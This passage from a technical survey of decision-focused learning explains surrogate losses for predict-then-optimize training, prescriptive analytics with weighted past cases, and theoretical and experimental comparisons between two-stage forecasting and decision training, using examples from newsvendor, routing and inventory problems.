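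The directional gradients of Gupta and Huang lead to the same difference of decisions. They start from the fact that the true cost of a decision, $c^\top w^*(\hat c)$, is the rate at which the optimal value $z^*(\hat c)$ changes as the forecast moves in the direction $c$. Replacing this rate with a finite step gives the loss

$$\frac{z^*(\hat c + hc) - z^*(\hat c)}{h},$$

which has no jumps. At (10, 10.5) it is 9.5 for $h = 1$ and 10, the true cost of route A, for $h = 0.1$. Shrinking $h$ as the data grow is what makes the approximation error vanish.

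Score-function estimators change the forecaster instead. The model outputs a probability distribution $p_\theta$ over cost vectors, the training program draws a forecast $\tilde c$ from it, and the optimizer solves for that draw. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(\tilde c, c)] = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Regret}(\tilde c, c)\; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tilde c)\right].$$

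Training makes draws with low regret more likely. The steps after the draw don't have to be differentiable, so the objective can be nonlinear and the optimizer can be any program. But a single draw gives little information about which part of the forecast caused the regret, and the gradient estimates are noisy unless they are averaged over many draws, each of which requires another run of the optimizer.

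### Learning a substitute for regret

Shah and colleagues (2022) do the slow work of solving optimization problems before they train the forecaster. For each past case, they sample many forecasts near the true costs, solve the problem for each forecast, and record the regret. They then fit a simple function, such as a weighted squared error, to those results and train the forecaster on the fitted functions. They call these functions *locally optimized decision losses* because each case has its own loss, fitted near its true costs.

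The method only requires computing regret, so it also works for problems that are not convex. Its weakness is that the fitted loss may not match regret well. For the driver, a weighted squared error treats forecasts of 16 and 2 for B the same, since both are wrong by 7, although only 16 leads to the wrong route. Some versions therefore weight overestimates and underestimates differently. A misspecified model can also produce forecasts far from the sampled ones, where nothing constrains the fitted loss.

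Solving for $S$ samples in each of $n$ cases takes $Sn$ solver calls. Rodriguez-Diaz, Bansak and Paulson (2025) point out in *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* that, after those calls, each pass over the data takes the same amount of computation as in the two-stage pipeline.

### Ranking the best decision first

The optimizer picks the right decision whenever that decision has the lowest forecast cost of all feasible ones. Mulamba and colleagues (2021) turned this into a *contrastive loss*. They keep a pool of feasible decisions, starting with the best decisions from the training cases, and add up the amounts by which the best decision's forecast cost exceeds the others':

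$$\sum_{w' \in \text{pool}} \hat c^\top \left(w^*(c) - w'\right).$$

Evaluating this loss takes only multiplication, so the optimizer is needed only to enlarge the pool, typically for 5% of the cases in each pass. A simpler form compares the best decision only with the pool member that has the lowest forecast cost. Ranking losses use more of the order of decisions by true cost, for example by comparing many pairs whose true costs differ.

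Summing over the pool gives a constant gradient, so training keeps widening the gaps long after the ranking is right. The single-rival form can stop too early. Mandi and colleagues give the example of two items worth 5 and 10. Forecasts of 8 and 8.01 rank them correctly, so training stops, but a tiny change in either one can reverse the choice. SPO+ avoids this by requiring a gap of 2.5. Differentiating through a smoothed optimizer also helps, because the gradient of the smoothed decision pushes the forecasts apart when they are nearly tied.

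A pool can also lack an important competing solution. *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning for Linear Optimization Problems* (Berden, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues, 2025) tested the pool method with the solver called 5% of the time, and the method had higher regret than least squares on two of three benchmarks.

### Training with fewer solver calls

For linear problems, Berden and colleagues found a small set of rivals that is always sufficient. A corner of a polyhedron is optimal exactly when none of its neighbouring corners is cheaper, the fact that underlies the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs. Their loss, LAVA, adds up the comparisons with the neighbours $N$ of the best decision:

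$$\sum_{w' \in N} \max\left\{\hat c^\top w^*(c) - \hat c^\top w',\; -\epsilon\right\}.$$

The loss is convex, and each neighbour stops contributing to the gradient once its forecast cost is higher by $\epsilon$, set at 0.1. For the driver, B's only neighbour is A, and the loss at (10, 10.5) is 0.5. On random linear programs, removing this cut-off raised normalized regret (regret as a fraction of total cost) from 0.016 to 0.166.

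LAVA lists the neighbours before training and never calls the optimizer again. It does not use the true costs, so it cannot give a neighbour that is an hour slower than the optimal solution more weight than one that is a minute slower. The list is also hard to compile for *degenerate* corners, where more constraints meet than are needed to fix the point. The simplex method describes a corner by a set of variables called a basis, and a degenerate corner has many bases, at least 39 billion in one example with 100 variables. A special rule for moving between bases avoids visiting them all, but listing the neighbours is still slow for routing problems, which are highly degenerate.

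Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues use prices. Their method covers problems in which each member of a group picks one option and shared limits link the choices. Suppose a program assigns refugees to towns with a limited number of places, and $\hat y_j$ is a forecast of how well one person would do in town $j$. Solving the assignment once gives a price $\lambda_j$ for a place in each town. If each person then takes the town with the highest $\hat y_j - \lambda_j$, the result is close to the full assignment. The training loss replaces this hard choice with the probabilities

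$$\tilde z_j = \frac{\exp\left((\hat y_j - \lambda_j)/\tau\right)}{\sum_i \exp\left((\hat y_i - \lambda_i)/\tau\right)},$$

and training maximizes the true value of the resulting mixture. The prices go stale as the forecasts change, so the optimizer recomputes them every $U$ passes, which divides the solving time by $U$. Regret goes to zero as the loss approaches its minimum and the temperature $\tau$ falls, provided that the problem has whole-number solutions even when fractions are allowed and that each group has a clear winner. This loss trained poorly when places were scarce, so in practice they also subtract the prices from the true values and mix in some squared error.

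### PEAR: projecting the ordinary error

Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, simplify the calculation behind differentiable layers. While the set of binding constraints stays the same, they prove, the gradient of regret is

$$\nabla_{\hat c}\,\text{Regret} = P(\hat c - c), \qquad P = H^{-1} - H^{-1}J^\top (J H^{-1} J^\top)^{-1} J H^{-1}.$$

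$\hat c - c$ is the gradient of squared error, apart from a factor of 2. $H$ is the curvature of the objective, and $J$ has one row for each binding constraint. The matrix $P$ rescales the error by the curvature and removes the part that cannot move the decision without breaking a constraint.

In the haulier's problem the forecast error is (0, 1.5). The shares must add up to 1, so adding the same amount to both forecasts cannot change them. Removing the average error, 0.75, from both entries leaves $(-0.75, 0.75)$, and dividing by the curvature, 2, gives $(-0.375, 0.375)$, the same gradient as the KKT conditions give. A forecast of (15, 15.5) adds five minutes to both routes and has the same gradient. The extra minutes don't affect the decision, so training on regret never corrects them.

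The method, called PEAR, solves the optimization problem once per case to find the binding constraints, then solves a linear system with one equation for each of them. The theorem assumes that the objective is curved in every direction, that the binding constraints are independent of each other, and that each binding inequality has a positive Lagrange multiplier. Linear problems fail the first condition, so PEAR adds a quadratic term to them. But as Mandi and colleagues described, the constraints at a corner leave no direction to move in, so the projection is zero. Lee and colleagues therefore add back some of the discarded error, scaled to a tenth of the length of the projected part. This can redirect a weak gradient but leaves a gradient of exactly zero unchanged, and the result is no longer the gradient of regret. On their hardest routing test, the addition made almost no difference. The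 strength of the smoothing mattered much more. Reducing it to a tenth of the usual amount raised regret from 4.2% to 9.4%.

### Computing cost

In the table, $U$ is the number of passes between price updates and $S$ is the number of sampled forecasts per case. The times are in seconds and come from two sets of tests on different computers, so only times in the same column can be compared. The linear programs are random, with 150 variables and 50 constraints. Both route columns use a 5-by-5 grid with 40 roads, and the portfolios contain shares from the S&P 100. CaVE, one of the baselines, measures the angle between a forecast and the cone of cost vectors that make the best decision optimal.

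| Method | Main requirements | Optimizer work per case in each pass | Linear programs (Berden and colleagues) | Routes (Berden and colleagues) | Routes (Lee and colleagues) | Portfolios (Lee and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | True costs | None | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 6–9 | 33 |
| SPO+ | Linear objective, true costs | One solve | 180 | 19 | 43 | – |
| Differentiable layers | Convex problem, smooth or smoothed | One solve and a large linear system | – | – | – | 148 (OptNet), 322 (cvxpylayers) |
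| Perturbed Fenchel–Young | Linear objective, best past decisions | One solve per noise draw | 106 | 30 | 49 | – |
| Black-box interpolation | Linear objective | Two solves | – | – | 85 | – |
| Score function | Forecaster that outputs a distribution | One solve per draw | – | – | – | – |
| Locally optimized losses | Regret computable for sampled forecasts | None, after $S$ solves | – | – | – | – |
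| Contrastive loss with pool | Linear objective, best past decisions | A solve for 5% of cases | 8 | 0.6 | – | – |
| CaVE | Linear constraints, best past decisions | One small quadratic program | 469 | 3 | – | – |
| LAVA | Linear constraints, few degenerate corners | None, after listing neighbours | 6 | 13 | 45 | – |
| Dual-guided loss | Pick-one groups with shared limits | $1/U$ of a solve | – | – | – | – |
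| PEAR | Linear or quadratic objective, stable binding constraints | One solve and a small linear system | – | – | 38 | 122 |

LAVA trained about thirty times faster than SPO+ on the random linear programs. On the grid, it saved about a third of the time in its inventors' tests and none in those of Lee and colleagues, because it spends most of its time there listing neighbours. PEAR's advantage over SPO+ on the grid also varied from about 11% on the hardest version of the problem to 44% on an easier one.

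Plots by Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues show that, on their larger problems, a differentiable layer eventually reached the lowest regret by a modest margin, but took around a hundred times as long as the dual-guided loss needed to level off. Mandi and colleagues reduced the layer's computation with DYS-Net, which approximates the optimizer by repeated matrix multiplication. Combined with a contrastive loss, DYS-Net needed a third of SPO+'s training time when the decisions were routes, and had slightly higher regret.

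### When the unknowns are in the constraints

Most of these methods assume that the feasible set is known, but often it isn't. For example, a van may have a known capacity but carry parcels of unknown weight, or a power station may have to meet a demand that isn't known yet. A plan that satisfies the forecast constraints may then be impossible to carry out.

Regret as defined so far can reward bad forecasts in such cases. Suppose an operator must schedule at least as much electricity as customers will use, at a cost of 2 per unit. If the forecast is 30 and demand is 50, the plan costs 60, while the best feasible plan in hindsight costs 100. The regret is $-40$, so minimizing regret favors underestimating demand.

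The usual remedy is to include the cost of repairing the plan. If the operator can buy emergency power at 10 per unit, a forecast of $\hat D$ leads to a total cost of

$$2\hat D + 10\,(D - \hat D)^+ ,$$

which is the newsvendor's cost, with the same prices as in the earlier example. If demand is spread as it was there, training leads to a forecast of 80 instead of the average, 50. An emergency price of 4 would lead to a forecast of 50, and a price of 20 to one of 90. Whoever sets the repair cost also sets the forecast.

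The gradient is easy to compute here because the plan changes one for one with the forecast. In general, repairing a plan is itself a decision problem, such as choosing which parcels to leave behind when the van is too heavy, and training has to account for both problems. Differentiable layers can do this if both are smooth, since the KKT conditions contain the coefficients of both the constraints and the objective. Score-function estimators and learned losses also apply, because they need only the final cost. The forms of SPO+, LAVA and PEAR described here do not apply.

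Sometimes one can move the unknowns from the constraints into the objective by solving an equivalent problem. For example, pipe capacities are constraints when the aim is to send as much water as possible through a network. In the equivalent problem, the aim is to find the set of pipes with the smallest total capacity whose closure would stop the flow, so the capacities are in the objective. This identifies the bottleneck, but the operator still needs a plan for the flow itself.

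Some plans cannot be repaired, such as one that has a crane lift a load that is too heavy for it. In these cases, a planner may want the constraint to hold with, say, 99% probability, which requires a forecast of the distribution instead of a single number.

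## Mapping data straight to decisions

A planner can use the outcomes of similar past cases as the distribution of possible outcomes for the present one, without a forecasting formula or a point forecast. The optimizer then picks the decision with the lowest average cost over those outcomes. Other methods also leave out the optimizer and train a formula or a neural network to output the decision directly.

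### Weighting past cases

Bertsimas and Kallus (2014), in *From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics*, start from $N$ past cases, each with features $x_i$ and an outcome $y_i$, such as that day's demand. Let $C(w; y)$ be the cost of decision $w$ when the outcome is $y$. For a new case with features $x$, each past case gets a weight $\kappa_i(x)$ according to its similarity to the new one, and the planner solves

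$$\min_{w \in S} \sum_{i=1}^N \kappa_i(x)\, C(w; y_i).$$

The weights come from standard forecasting methods. With nearest neighbours, the $k$ most similar past cases each get a weight of $1/k$. With kernel methods, the weight falls gradually as a past case's features become less similar to the new one's. A decision tree sorts past cases into groups using yes-or-no questions about their features, and those in the new case's group share the weight equally. A random forest averages the weights from many trees, each grown on a random part of the data.

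In the earlier newsvendor example, a unit costs 2 and a lost customer costs 10, so the best order is the 80th percentile of demand. Suppose the shop sells ice cream, has five days of records, and expects 20 degrees today. Each past day's score is 1 minus a tenth of the difference between its temperature and today's, and its weight is its score divided by the total of all five scores.

| Temperature | Demand | Score | Weight | Running total |
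|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 14° | 35 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 19° | 50 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 24° | 80 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 29° | 100 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Ban and Rudin (2019) prove in *The Big Data Newsvendor* that sorting is enough to solve this problem. The shop sorts the past demands in increasing order, adds up their weights, and orders the first demand at which the total reaches 0.8, which here is 80. Under the same weights, ordering the weighted average demand of 58.5 costs 202 on average, while ordering 80 costs 170. If the forecast were 11 degrees, the weights would shift towards the cooler days and the shop would order 35.

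Bertsimas and Kallus tested several kinds of weights on simulated data from a company that stocks five warehouses to serve 12 locations. With fewer than about 64 past cases, no method did better than ignoring the features and weighting all cases equally. With more cases, the weighted methods approached the lowest cost possible with those features, while equal weighting and point forecasts levelled off above it. Adding features of pure noise hurt some methods but barely affected trees and forests. Bertsimas and Kallus prove that nearest neighbours and kernels reach the optimum as the data grow, but they have only simulations for trees and forests. The basic method also assumes that the decision does not affect the outcome, which is false when, for example, a price affects demand.

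### The coefficient of prescriptiveness

To measure how much the features help, Bertsimas and Kallus define a *coefficient of prescriptiveness*, which compares three average costs on data held out from training:

$$P = 1 - \frac{\text{cost of the method} - \text{cost with perfect foresight}}{\text{cost when ignoring the features} - \text{cost with perfect foresight}} .$$

The numerator is the method's average regret. $P$ is 1 if the method does as well as perfect foresight, 0 if it does only as well as a method that ignores the features, and negative if it does worse than that.

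In the earlier newsvendor example, ordering 80 every day ignores the features and costs 180 on average, while perfect foresight costs 100. If using weather data lowered the average cost to 140, $P$ would be 0.5. The shop that orders mean demand has an average cost of 225, so its $P$ is $-0.56$.

A value well below 1 can mean that the features carry little information or that the method uses them badly. In the warehouse simulation, the best methods levelled off at 0.46 even though they had reached the lowest cost possible with the available features, which could not remove the remaining uncertainty. These features explained only 16% of the variance in demand, so features that look weak by the usual measure of accuracy can still bring a large saving.

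Bertsimas and Kallus also report a $P$ of 0.88 for a media company that distributes films on disc to shops in Europe. They grew forests on the company's sales records, film ratings and Google searches, and replayed 150 weeks of past restocking decisions at almost 20,000 locations. At four locations that they show in detail, their method scored between 0.85 and 0.90, while orders based on point forecasts from the same kind of forest scored between 0.40 and 0.57. Sales records do not show how many more discs a shop could have sold after running out, so Bertsimas and Kallus cut each shop's capacity to a quarter for the test, and the 0.88 applies to that reduced capacity.

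Later researchers have used $P$ to compare methods in fields such as energy trading and capacity planning. *Robust Data-driven Prescriptiveness Optimization* (2023) proposes choosing the policy that maximizes a cautious version of $P$.

### Fitting a decision rule

Ban and Rudin also studied rules that give the order as a formula, $q(x) = \beta^\top x$, and chose the coefficients $\beta$ that would have cost least on past data. In the ice cream shop, each unit short costs 8 (the penalty of 10 minus the 2 saved by not buying the unit) and each unsold unit costs 2, so training solves

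$$\min_\beta \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \left[\, 8\,(D_i - \beta^\top x_i)^+ + 2\,(\beta^\top x_i - D_i)^+ \right].$$

This is *quantile regression*, a standard statistical method for estimating a percentile, and a linear program can solve it. The order is therefore also a forecast of the 80th percentile of demand, and anyone can check it by seeing whether demand exceeds it on about one day in five.

They tested their methods on nurse staffing in the emergency room of a large British teaching hospital. Each nurse could look after five patients, and an agency nurse, called in when too few regular nurses were on shift, cost 2.5 times as much as a regular one. Compared with staffing by day of the week, the best quantile regression cut staffing costs on unseen data by 23%, and the kernel method cut them by 24%. The kernel method took 0.05 seconds per decision, and the regression took 114 seconds.

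A two-stage baseline, which forecast mean demand and then added a margin based on a normal distribution, cut the cost by 16%. Its confidence interval overlaps those of both leading methods, so the test doesn't establish that skipping the forecast helped. But when Ban and Rudin added summary statistics of past demand to the features, the baseline's cost rose to about eight times that of staffing by day of the week, while the kernel method and the regressions with a penalty on large coefficients improved.

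### Forests that split on cost

A standard random forest chooses its yes-or-no questions to reduce squared error, so it can miss a feature that matters only for the decision. Suppose a kiosk has the same costs as the ice cream shop, and half of all days have a football match. Demand is exactly 50 pies on days without a match, and either 0 or 100, with equal probability, on match days. Mean demand is 50 on both kinds of day, so separating them does not reduce squared error, but it does reduce cost. A kiosk that treats all days alike should order 100 pies, at an average cost of 200. One that separates them should order 50 on days without a match and 100 on match days, at an average cost of 150.

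Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization Forests*, grow trees by choosing the splits that reduce the cost of the resulting decisions. Bertsimas and Kallus had mentioned this idea in a footnote but considered it too slow for most problems, because each possible split requires solving two new optimization problems. Kallus and Mao solve the problem once for the unsplit group and estimate the saving from a split as

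$$\frac12 \sum_{j=1,2} p_j\, g_j^\top H^{-1} g_j .$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of cases in subgroup $j$, $g_j$ is the slope of that subgroup's average cost at the decision that is best for the whole group, and $H$ is the curvature of the whole group's cost. A steep slope means the subgroup would gain a lot from its own decision. If the cost is squared error, the formula reduces to the rule for an ordinary random forest.

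The approximation cut running time by up to a factor of a hundred and gave results close to solving every problem exactly. It requires that the average cost change smoothly with the decision and that the best decision not jump, so it does not cover linear programs whose solutions jump from corner to corner.

### Neural inventory policies

Large retailers have replaced both the forecast and the optimizer with neural networks. *Pivoting Retail Supply Chain with Deep Generative Techniques* (2024) describes a model, published by Qi and colleagues in 2023, that outputs the amount to reorder directly from the features. The Chinese retailer JD.com has let another kind of learned model place real orders. *ORPR* (2025) describes a 30-day trial in September 2025 in which the model restocked some combinations of product and warehouse and the company's existing algorithm restocked the rest.

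In *Deep Inventory Management* (2022), Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues at Amazon built a differentiable simulator from historical data. They train the ordering network by backpropagating the cost of a simulated run through time, much as decision-focused learning backpropagates through an optimizer. They report that the policy outperformed newsvendor baselines in simulations and in real deployments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Networks* (2023) points out that the approach relies on calculating how a new policy would have performed in a past scenario. That is reasonable when demand doesn't depend on what the shop orders.

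*Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023) reports three live trials at a large online retailer, lasting several months and covering thousands of products. The trials compared a learned policy with the retailer's existing one, which tops stock up to a target level. In one trial, the learned policy held 15.2% less stock, with no significant change in reward, the measure that training tries to maximize. In the other two, the researchers trained the policy on a simulator with a different model of how ordered goods arrive. Its reward was 3.5% and 2.7% higher than the existing policy's, and it held more stock. The learned and existing policies differed in many ways, so the trials do not show how much of these gains came from dropping the forecast.

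Such networks need a lot of data, and even a full year may provide only a few hundred observations per product. *Deep Learning for Perishable Inventory Systems with Human Knowledge* (2026) compares a network that outputs the order directly with one that learns only a target stock level and uses a fixed calculation for the stock left when the delivery arrives. The findings suggest that building in such knowledge makes these policies more effective and reliable.

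### Learning to optimize from features

Another line of research trains neural networks to imitate optimizers, so that a network given the costs of a problem quickly returns a near-optimal solution. Gradients pass through such a network easily, so it can be placed after a forecaster during training. In *Learning Joint Models of Prediction and Optimization*, Kotary, Di Vito and colleagues (2024) found that the solutions get worse as the forecaster trains, because its forecasts drift away from the examples that the network learned from.

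Their alternative, *learning to optimize from features*, trains one network to map features to a solution without a forecast in between. The true costs are used only to score its solutions. On three kinds of problem, the method had much lower regret than the two-stage pipeline and was competitive with training through an exact optimizer. It also succeeded on a non-convex problem where training through the optimizer failed. However, the features in these tests were random functions of the true costs, so they probably contained more information about the costs than a planner usually has.

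### Constraints, inspection and retraining

Decision-focused learning and the weighted methods both call an optimizer for each new decision, so every decision satisfies the known constraints. A fitted formula skips this step, so its decisions can violate them. Bertsimas and Kallus give the example of a portfolio whose shares must add up to 1. Requiring this in every training case makes the same few coefficients satisfy one equation per case, and still does not guarantee that the shares add up to 1 in a new case. Correcting the formula's output afterwards makes training non-convex, which is less of an obstacle for neural networks. Kotary and colleagues use several techniques, including penalties that grow while the network violates a constraint. In another, the network chooses some of the variables and the rest are calculated from the constraints. Small violations can remain, which a final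 correction has to remove.

The methods also differ in what a person can inspect. With weighted cases, a manager can see which past days led to an order of 80 and object if one of them was unusual. A manager can read a single tree as a chart that leads from a few questions to a decision. Decision-focused learning produces a forecast that people can inspect, though training may have distorted it. A network that outputs orders directly may have no intermediate result to inspect. *JD.com Improves Fulfillment Efficiency with Data-driven Integrated Assortment Planning and Inventory Allocation* (2025) notes that the model of Qi and colleagues learned to forecast sales but did not use those forecasts in its inventory decisions. JD.com's newer system uses its sales forecasts to make these decisions, so analysts can check whether a poor stock level came from a poor forecast.

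Suppose the penalty for a lost customer rises from 10 to 50. The best order is now the 96th percentile of demand, which the ice cream shop can read from the same table as 100. It can do this without retraining because the weights do not depend on the costs. A forecaster trained on the old penalty would still output about 80, and an optimizer that takes this as the demand would order 80. Forests that split on cost can use the new penalty when they choose the order, but their groups still reflect the old one. A fitted formula or a network needs retraining, unless the penalty was one of its inputs and varied during training.

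*Scalable Dynamic Pricing of Substitutable Products through Structure-Guided Policy Learning* (Su, Désir and Parmentier, 2026) compares two networks for pricing competing products, such as flights on the same route. One sets the prices directly. The other estimates the value of keeping a seat for a later customer, and a known formula turns that value into a price. The formula is optimal under a standard model of customer choice, and the network that used it earned more when simulated customers followed that model. When the simulation mixed several types of customer, the network that set prices directly earned more.

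## When decision training wins and when it loses

An assumption built into a method helps when it is true and hurts when it is false. This was the case for the pricing networks of Su and colleagues, and it also applies to the choice between the two-stage pipeline and decision-focused learning. The two-stage pipeline depends heavily on the forecaster's model being right. Decision training can partly make up for a wrong model, but it uses the data less efficiently.

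### The best decisions a wrong model allows

Even when no model in the family matches the true relation between features and costs, one can estimate the average cost of each model's decisions from what they would have cost in past cases. For linear problems with a known feasible set, Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) prove in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* that the largest error in these estimates, across a family of limited complexity, shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$ as the number of cases $n$ grows. With enough training cases, the model whose decisions cost least on them therefore has an average cost close to the lowest that the family allows. Least squares offers no such guarantee, because a different model may have the lowest squared error.

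The guarantee applies to minimizing regret itself, not to SPO+, which only experiments support when the model is misspecified. SPO+ does have a guarantee when the model is well specified, but Hu and colleagues expect least squares to do better in that case.

### Why a correct model favours the two-stage pipeline

In the earlier example, a shop should order the 80th percentile of demand. Assume that demand is normally distributed and that the shop knows its standard deviation $\sigma$ but not its mean. In the two-stage pipeline, the shop estimates the mean by averaging demand over the past $n$ days, which is the maximum likelihood estimate, and orders $0.84\sigma$ more than that. With decision training, it chooses the mean that would have led to the lowest total cost on those days, which amounts to ordering the 80th percentile of the recorded demands.

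Both orders approach the best one as the number of records grows, but the decision-trained order varies more from sample to sample. This is because the pipeline's average uses the exact size of every recorded demand, while the 80th percentile depends mostly on how many demands lie above and below a given value. For large $n$, the variance of the decision-trained order is about $2.04\,\sigma^2/n$, against $\sigma^2/n$ for the pipeline. Near the optimum, the extra cost grows with the square of the error in the order, so decision training has about twice the average regret.

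*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this result. "Estimate-then-optimize" is the two-stage pipeline with a maximum likelihood fit. "Integrated-estimation-optimization" chooses the model parameters whose decisions have the lowest cost on the training data. Sample average approximation uses no model of demand and picks the decision with the lowest average cost over the past cases.

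When the model family contains the true distribution, the regret of all three methods shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so Elmachtoub and colleagues multiply each regret by $n$ and compare the distributions that the results approach. They find *first-order stochastic dominance*, meaning that for any threshold, the two-stage pipeline's scaled regret is no more likely to exceed it than integrated estimation's. Integrated estimation has the same advantage over sample average approximation. In the shop's case, the decision-trained order's error is about 1.43 times as large as the two-stage order's, in both typical and unlucky samples. Dominance is a stronger result than a lower average regret, because a method with a low average can still do badly in the worst samples.

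The proof uses the fact that, near the optimum, regret is approximately a quadratic function of the errors in the estimated parameters. Maximum likelihood is *efficient*, meaning that in large samples its errors have the smallest variance a well-behaved estimator can achieve (the Cramér–Rao bound). Choosing the parameters by decision cost therefore cannot give a smaller variance. The theorem also covers constraints and features, provided that the costs and decisions vary smoothly.

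Decision training does better than two-stage training when the model is misspecified. Suppose the shop still assumes a normal distribution, with the correct standard deviation of 28.9, but demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. A unit still costs 2 and a lost customer 10. The two-stage order settles at 74.3 instead of the optimal 80, which costs an extra 1.6 per day on average, and more data doesn't fix this. Decision training reaches 80 by setting the mean to 55.7, although the true mean is 50.

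Even so, the pipeline can do better with a wrong model when data are scarce. By the large-sample approximation, the average regret is $80/n$ with decision training and $1.6 + 42/n$ with the pipeline, so decision training has lower regret only after about 24 days of records. Elmachtoub and colleagues tested newsvendor and portfolio problems with various degrees of misspecification. Their results agree with the theory in large samples and show similar trends in smaller ones.

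### Near-ties in linear problems

The smoothness conditions fail in linear problems, where the best decision jumps from one corner of the feasible region to another. Hu and colleagues compare fitting a well-specified model by least squares with fitting it by exactly minimizing the cost of its decisions on the training data. Without further assumptions about the problem, the regret bounds for both methods shrink at the same rate, roughly $n^{-1/2}$.

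These bounds have to cover the worst possible problem, in which the best and second-best decisions are nearly tied for most inputs and tiny forecast errors keep reversing the choice. Most actual problems are less extreme. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the difference in expected cost between the best corner and the next-best one when the features are $x$. Hu and colleagues assume that

$$\mathbb{P}\left(0 < \Delta(X) \le \delta\right) \le \left(\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{B}\right)^{\alpha} \quad \text{for every } \delta > 0,$$

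where $B$ measures the size of the feasible set and $\gamma$ is a constant. The exponent $\alpha$ describes how rare near-ties are. At $\alpha = 0$ the condition allows anything. At $\alpha = 1$, halving $\delta$ halves the bound on the share of cases with a gap that small, which is what happens when the gaps are spread evenly. If the gap never falls below some fixed size, $\alpha$ can be as large as one likes.

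Roughly, a forecast error of size $\epsilon$ changes the decision only if the gap is of that size or smaller, which happens in a share of cases proportional to $\epsilon^\alpha$. Each changed decision adds regret at most proportional to $\epsilon$, so the average regret is of order $\epsilon^{1+\alpha}$. With least squares and a simple parametric model, $\epsilon$ shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, which gives regret of order $n^{-(1+\alpha)/2}$. Hu and colleagues prove this rate, and prove that decision training achieves $n^{-(1+\alpha)/(2+\alpha)}$, both up to logarithmic factors.

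| Exponent $\alpha$ | Regret, least squares | Regret, decision training | Extra data to cut regret tenfold, least squares | Extra data to cut regret tenfold, decision training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | 100 times | 100 times |
| 1 | $n^{-1}$ | $n^{-2/3}$ | 10 times | 32 times |
| 2 | $n^{-3/2}$ | $n^{-3/4}$ | 5 times | 22 times |

Better algorithms cannot close this gap without stronger assumptions. Hu and colleagues show that a method that assumes only that the best decision rule belongs to a given set cannot beat the decision-training rate on every such problem. Least squares also assumes that the forecasts themselves follow a known form. Liu describes the difference as a loss of information, because turning a forecast into a decision, and then into a cost, discards much of what the data contain.

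In their simplest example, the decision is 1 or −1, and the goal is to minimize the decision times an unknown number $Y$. $Y$ equals a feature $x$, spread evenly between −1 and 1, plus noise with a variance of 1. The model forecasts $x - \theta$, so the decision switches at $x = \theta$. The true value of $\theta$ is 0, so an error in $\theta$ causes wrong decisions only when $x$ is between 0 and $\theta$, and the regret is $\theta^2/2$. The least-squares estimate of $\theta$ has a variance of $1/n$, so its average regret is $1/(2n)$.

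Hu and colleagues simulated this 500 times for each of many sample sizes between 32 and 2,048. The regret fell like $n^{-1.02}$ with least squares and like $n^{-0.67}$ with decision training, very close to the theory for $\alpha = 1$. Moving $\theta$ between two neighbouring values of $x$ in the data changes the squared error but no past decision, so decision training has no basis for choosing among the values in between. Without noise, least squares finds $\theta$ exactly, while decision training can only narrow it down to the interval between two observations.

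### Routes and power stations

Elmachtoub and Grigas designed the experiment that later researchers have most often copied. A driver crosses a 5-by-5 grid with 40 roads, and the cost of road $j$ is

$$c_j = \left[\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}(B^*x)_j + 3\right)^{\text{deg}} + 1\right]\varepsilon_j .$$

The five features $x$ are normally distributed, $B^*$ is a matrix of random zeros and ones, and $\varepsilon_j$ is 1 or, in the noisy version, a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5. The forecasting model is linear, so the exponent deg controls how misspecified it is, and the model is correct when deg is 1. When deg is 8, a road's cost rises from 257 to 65,537 as its feature term goes from −1 to 1, and no straight line fits that curve well.

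Elmachtoub and Grigas trained linear models with SPO+, squared error and absolute error on 100, 1,000 or 5,000 cases, and measured regret on 10,000 new ones. They repeated each setting 50 times, with a different $B^*$ each time. The three linear methods performed about equally well at degree 1 and at degree 2, where a linear model is only slightly wrong. Squared error did slightly better when the costs were noisy, and Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest that SPO+ may overfit when data are noisy and scarce.

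At higher degrees, SPO+ generally had the lowest regret. Some of its lead over least squares comes from the extreme costs that high degrees create, because squared error is sensitive to outliers. With 1,000 cases at degrees 6 and 8, absolute error did better than squared error, although it uses no information about routes. SPO+ still beat absolute error by a clear margin.

They also trained a random forest for each road, which can learn a curve of any shape. With 100 or 1,000 cases, the forests were almost always the worst method, though at degrees 6 and 8 with 1,000 cases they beat least squares but not SPO+. With 5,000 cases, they did about as well as SPO+. The forests used standard settings, so the test does not show how well carefully tuned forests would have done. The pattern was the same in a similar test with portfolios of 50 assets, but the misspecification had to be greater before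 SPO+ had an advantage.

Hu and colleagues ran a version of the route problem with a degree-5 relation and 50 to 1,000 training cases. They used SPO+ for decision training because minimizing regret exactly was not feasible. With a formula that contained the true relation, least squares had lower regret than SPO+. With a linear formula, which could not fit the true relation, SPO+ had lower regret than least squares, though its regret was still high. They also tested a kernel model, which can approximate any smooth curve. Least squares with the kernel did only slightly worse than with the correct formula, and its regret approached zero, while SPO+ with the same kernel did worse. The kernel made SPO+ so slow that they switched to an approximate training method above 500 cases, which may account for part of the difference.

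When the true relationship is strongly curved, a straight line trained with SPO+ beats one fitted by least squares, but both can lose to a curve fitted by least squares. A test of decision training should therefore include the best available forecaster as well as the same simple model trained for accuracy.

A method that needs less computation can also achieve much of the gain. In the electricity scheduling test of Donti and colleagues, decision training cut the cost by 38.6%, but their results imply that giving more weight to the costly training cases, without differentiating through the optimizer, cut it by about 33%.

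### A benchmark of eleven methods

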